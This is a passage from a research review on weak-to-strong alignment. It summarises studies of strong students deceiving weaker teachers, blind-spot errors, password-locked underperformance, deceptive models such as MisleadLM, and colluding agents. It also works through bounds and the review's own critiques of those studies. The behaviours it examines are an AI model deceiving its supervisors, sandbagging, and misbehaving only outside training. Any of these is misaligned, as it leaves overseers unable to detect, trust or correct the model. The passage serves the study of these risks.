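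Yang and colleagues also looked for deception without any conflict, by comparing ordinary students with the ceiling model. Most of these "absolute" scores were well above zero and rose with the capability gap. But a student that simply copies its teacher also gets a high absolute score. Suppose the teacher makes 100 mistakes and the student copies them all. If the ceiling model gets 95 of those examples right, 80 of them with a probability of at least 0.75, the student's score is 80/95, or 0.84. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of wrong labels from a tendency to deceive in this setting, so they rely mainly on the experiments with a conflict.

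### Filtering the labels and adding an intermediate teacher

Removing wrong or low-confidence labels might reduce deception if those labels reveal what the teacher doesn't know. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping only the examples on which the teacher gave the right reply a probability of at least 0.75, and they cut the helpfulness data to the same number of examples. This didn't effectively lower the deception score in preference optimization with an implicit conflict. Giving low-confidence labels less weight in reward modelling also had only a limited effect.

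Yang and colleagues suggest that students may infer the teacher's weak areas from the topics missing from the filtered data. A simpler possibility is that filtering removes the harmlessness labels for the examples at issue, so no labels on them directly oppose the helpfulness data. In the explicit version, they expected filtering to work because the student would rarely be wrong on the remaining training examples and the conflict term would seldom apply.

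An intermediate teacher helped more. The original teacher first trained a model of intermediate strength, which then labelled new data for Mistral-7B. The helpfulness data was used only in this last step. Compared with direct training, this improved Mistral's accuracy on harmlessness and consistently lowered the deception score, although Yang and colleagues say much room for improvement remains.

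They attribute the benefit to the intermediate model knowing some answers that the original teacher doesn't, so its labels can counteract the conflicting objective on examples where the original teacher's couldn't. The score still used the original teacher's knowledge as the cutoff, so switching to a better teacher's cutoff doesn't explain the drop.

### Confident mistakes without a second objective

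Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied students with no added conflict. They looked for cases in which the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is unsure. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 8 billion as the student. They drew 15,000 pairs of replies from each of two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and split each sample into three sets of 5,000 for training the teacher, training the student and testing.

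Each model was trained either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learned to produce the preferred replies, or by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a reward model scored its replies. The teacher learned from human preferences, and the student learned from the teacher's preferences.

A model's confidence is again the probability it gives to the right reply, now based on the average log probability of each reply's tokens. The blind-spot score is the share of the student's mistakes where the student's confidence is below 0.25 and the teacher's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Unlike Yang and colleagues' score, it excludes cases where the teacher is confidently wrong, and it doesn't need a ceiling model. The accuracy in the table is calculated from the reported number of mistakes.

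| Dataset | Teacher's training | Student's training | Student's accuracy | Student's variance | Blind-spot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 50.1% | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RL | 49.7% | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | SFT | 50.0% | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | RL | 53.2% | 0.088 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 50.2% | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | RL | 44.0% | 0.041 | 0.162 |
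| HH-RLHF | RL | SFT | 50.0% | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | RL | 45.6% | 0.050 | 0.073 |

The variance measures how much the student's confidence changes when the teacher relabels the data. Osooli and colleagues had the teacher do this three times. The variance's rank correlation with the blind-spot score was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. They suggest using the variance as a warning sign, which a supervisor could calculate without true labels. They stress that eight settings are too few for a firm conclusion and that they haven't tested whether lowering the variance would prevent the mistakes.

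A bigger problem is that, by this measure, none of the students was much more accurate than random guessing, which is right half the time. The experiments therefore don't show that students generally learned the intended target and failed only in their teachers' blind spots. The average log probability of a reply may also be a poor guide to what a model has learned about harmlessness, particularly after SFT, which doesn't train the model to rank replies.

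Some link between confidence and the score is also built in, because a student whose confidence never falls below 0.25 must score zero. And the figures for the most extreme setting are hard to reconcile. Osooli and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.117 for the student's confidence across the test set, but confidence was below 0.2 on at least 898 of the 5,000 examples, which alone implies a standard deviation of at least 0.128.

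The comparison between datasets gives a reason to consider the student together with its teacher. Among RL-trained students, those with an RL-trained teacher had the higher blind-spot score on PKU-SafeRLHF, while those with an SFT-trained teacher had the higher score on HH-RLHF. Osooli and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that a teacher's training changes where the teacher is uncertain, and therefore which of its students' confident mistakes count as blind-spot errors.

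### A bound that allows the student to get worse

Osooli and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's error that doesn't assume projection. In the earlier notation, it is

$$d(f_S, f^*) \le \left(\sqrt{d(f_T, f^*)} + \sqrt{d(f_S, f_T)}\right)^2$$

A larger misfit raises the limit on the student's error in Osooli and colleagues' bound, whereas it lowers the limit in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. Both proofs expand the teacher's error in the same way. Without the projection theorem's premises, the last term of that expansion can be negative, so Osooli and colleagues allow for the worst case.

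The coin-flip student pulled towards the rival had a teacher with an error of 1.25. With a misfit of 0.5, the bound limits the student's error to 3.33, and the actual error was 2.25. The bound holds for a student with any objective, but for the same reason it can't show that the student has improved.

When Osooli and colleagues estimate the bound, they also replace the true reward with the teacher's confidence in the human-preferred reply, so their estimates don't directly measure how far the student is from the intended target.

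### Students that start with another objective

None of these students had a conflicting objective before the weak-to-strong training began. We can work out how much that matters in a linear model. If a student in the coin example starts at the rival, $(1, -1, 0)$, and trains on the labels of the teacher $(1, 0, 0.5)$ without any conflict term, gradient descent moves its second weight from −1 towards 0.

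| Training | Pull towards the rival in the loss | Rival as the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped when the initial distance has halved | depends on the starting point | $(1, -0.5, 0)$ |
| Continued to convergence | $(1, -0.5, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ |

The first column assumes that the conflicting objective influences the student as strongly as the teacher does. If that objective is part of the loss, the conflict persists however long the student trains. Training removes a conflicting preference that the student only starts with wherever the labels contradict it, but leaves it unchanged on inputs that never occur in training. Yang and colleagues' experiments resemble a conflict in the loss and don't test a conflicting starting preference.

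Experiments on hidden abilities come closer to testing a preference that the student has before training. Researchers have trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then fine-tuned them to restore the hidden ability. High-quality demonstrations restored nearly all of it, and lower-quality ones produced a moderate improvement. This suggests that even flawed supervision can partly override learned underperformance when the training examples contradict it. These experiments don't show what happens if a model behaves as intended throughout training and underperforms only outside it.

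*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tests a different kind of supervision, peer prediction, which scores a model's answers by how well they help predict other models' answers. One experiment uses a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the expert and compares a baseline model, a deceptively trained model and two models trained with peer prediction. The paper also tests MisleadLM, whose deceptive behaviour emerged from ordinary training on human feedback.

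The paper reports that resistance to deception increases with the capability gap, because the difference between the scores of honest and deceptive answers grows. The apparent contradiction with Yang and colleagues arises because the two studies measure different things. Yang and colleagues record where a student makes mistakes after learning from a teacher's labels, while the peer-prediction experiments test whether a scoring rule distinguishes honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction doesn't train a student to match the weak model's labels, so its success or failure wouldn't directly test the misfit theorems.

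*When Agents Collude* (2026) also uses a weaker model as the teacher, but trains the stronger students on text they generate themselves. The teacher, which was trained for honesty, gives the students a target distribution for each token. The paper then tests the students for misaligned actions and deceptive reports under pressure, both alone and in groups.

The theorems assume that the distribution of training inputs is fixed, but here it changes with the student's behaviour. That could help with a student that already has another objective, because the teacher can correct whatever misbehaviour appears in the student's own text. But if the student misbehaves only in situations that never arise in training, its text won't contain that misbehaviour for the teacher to correct.
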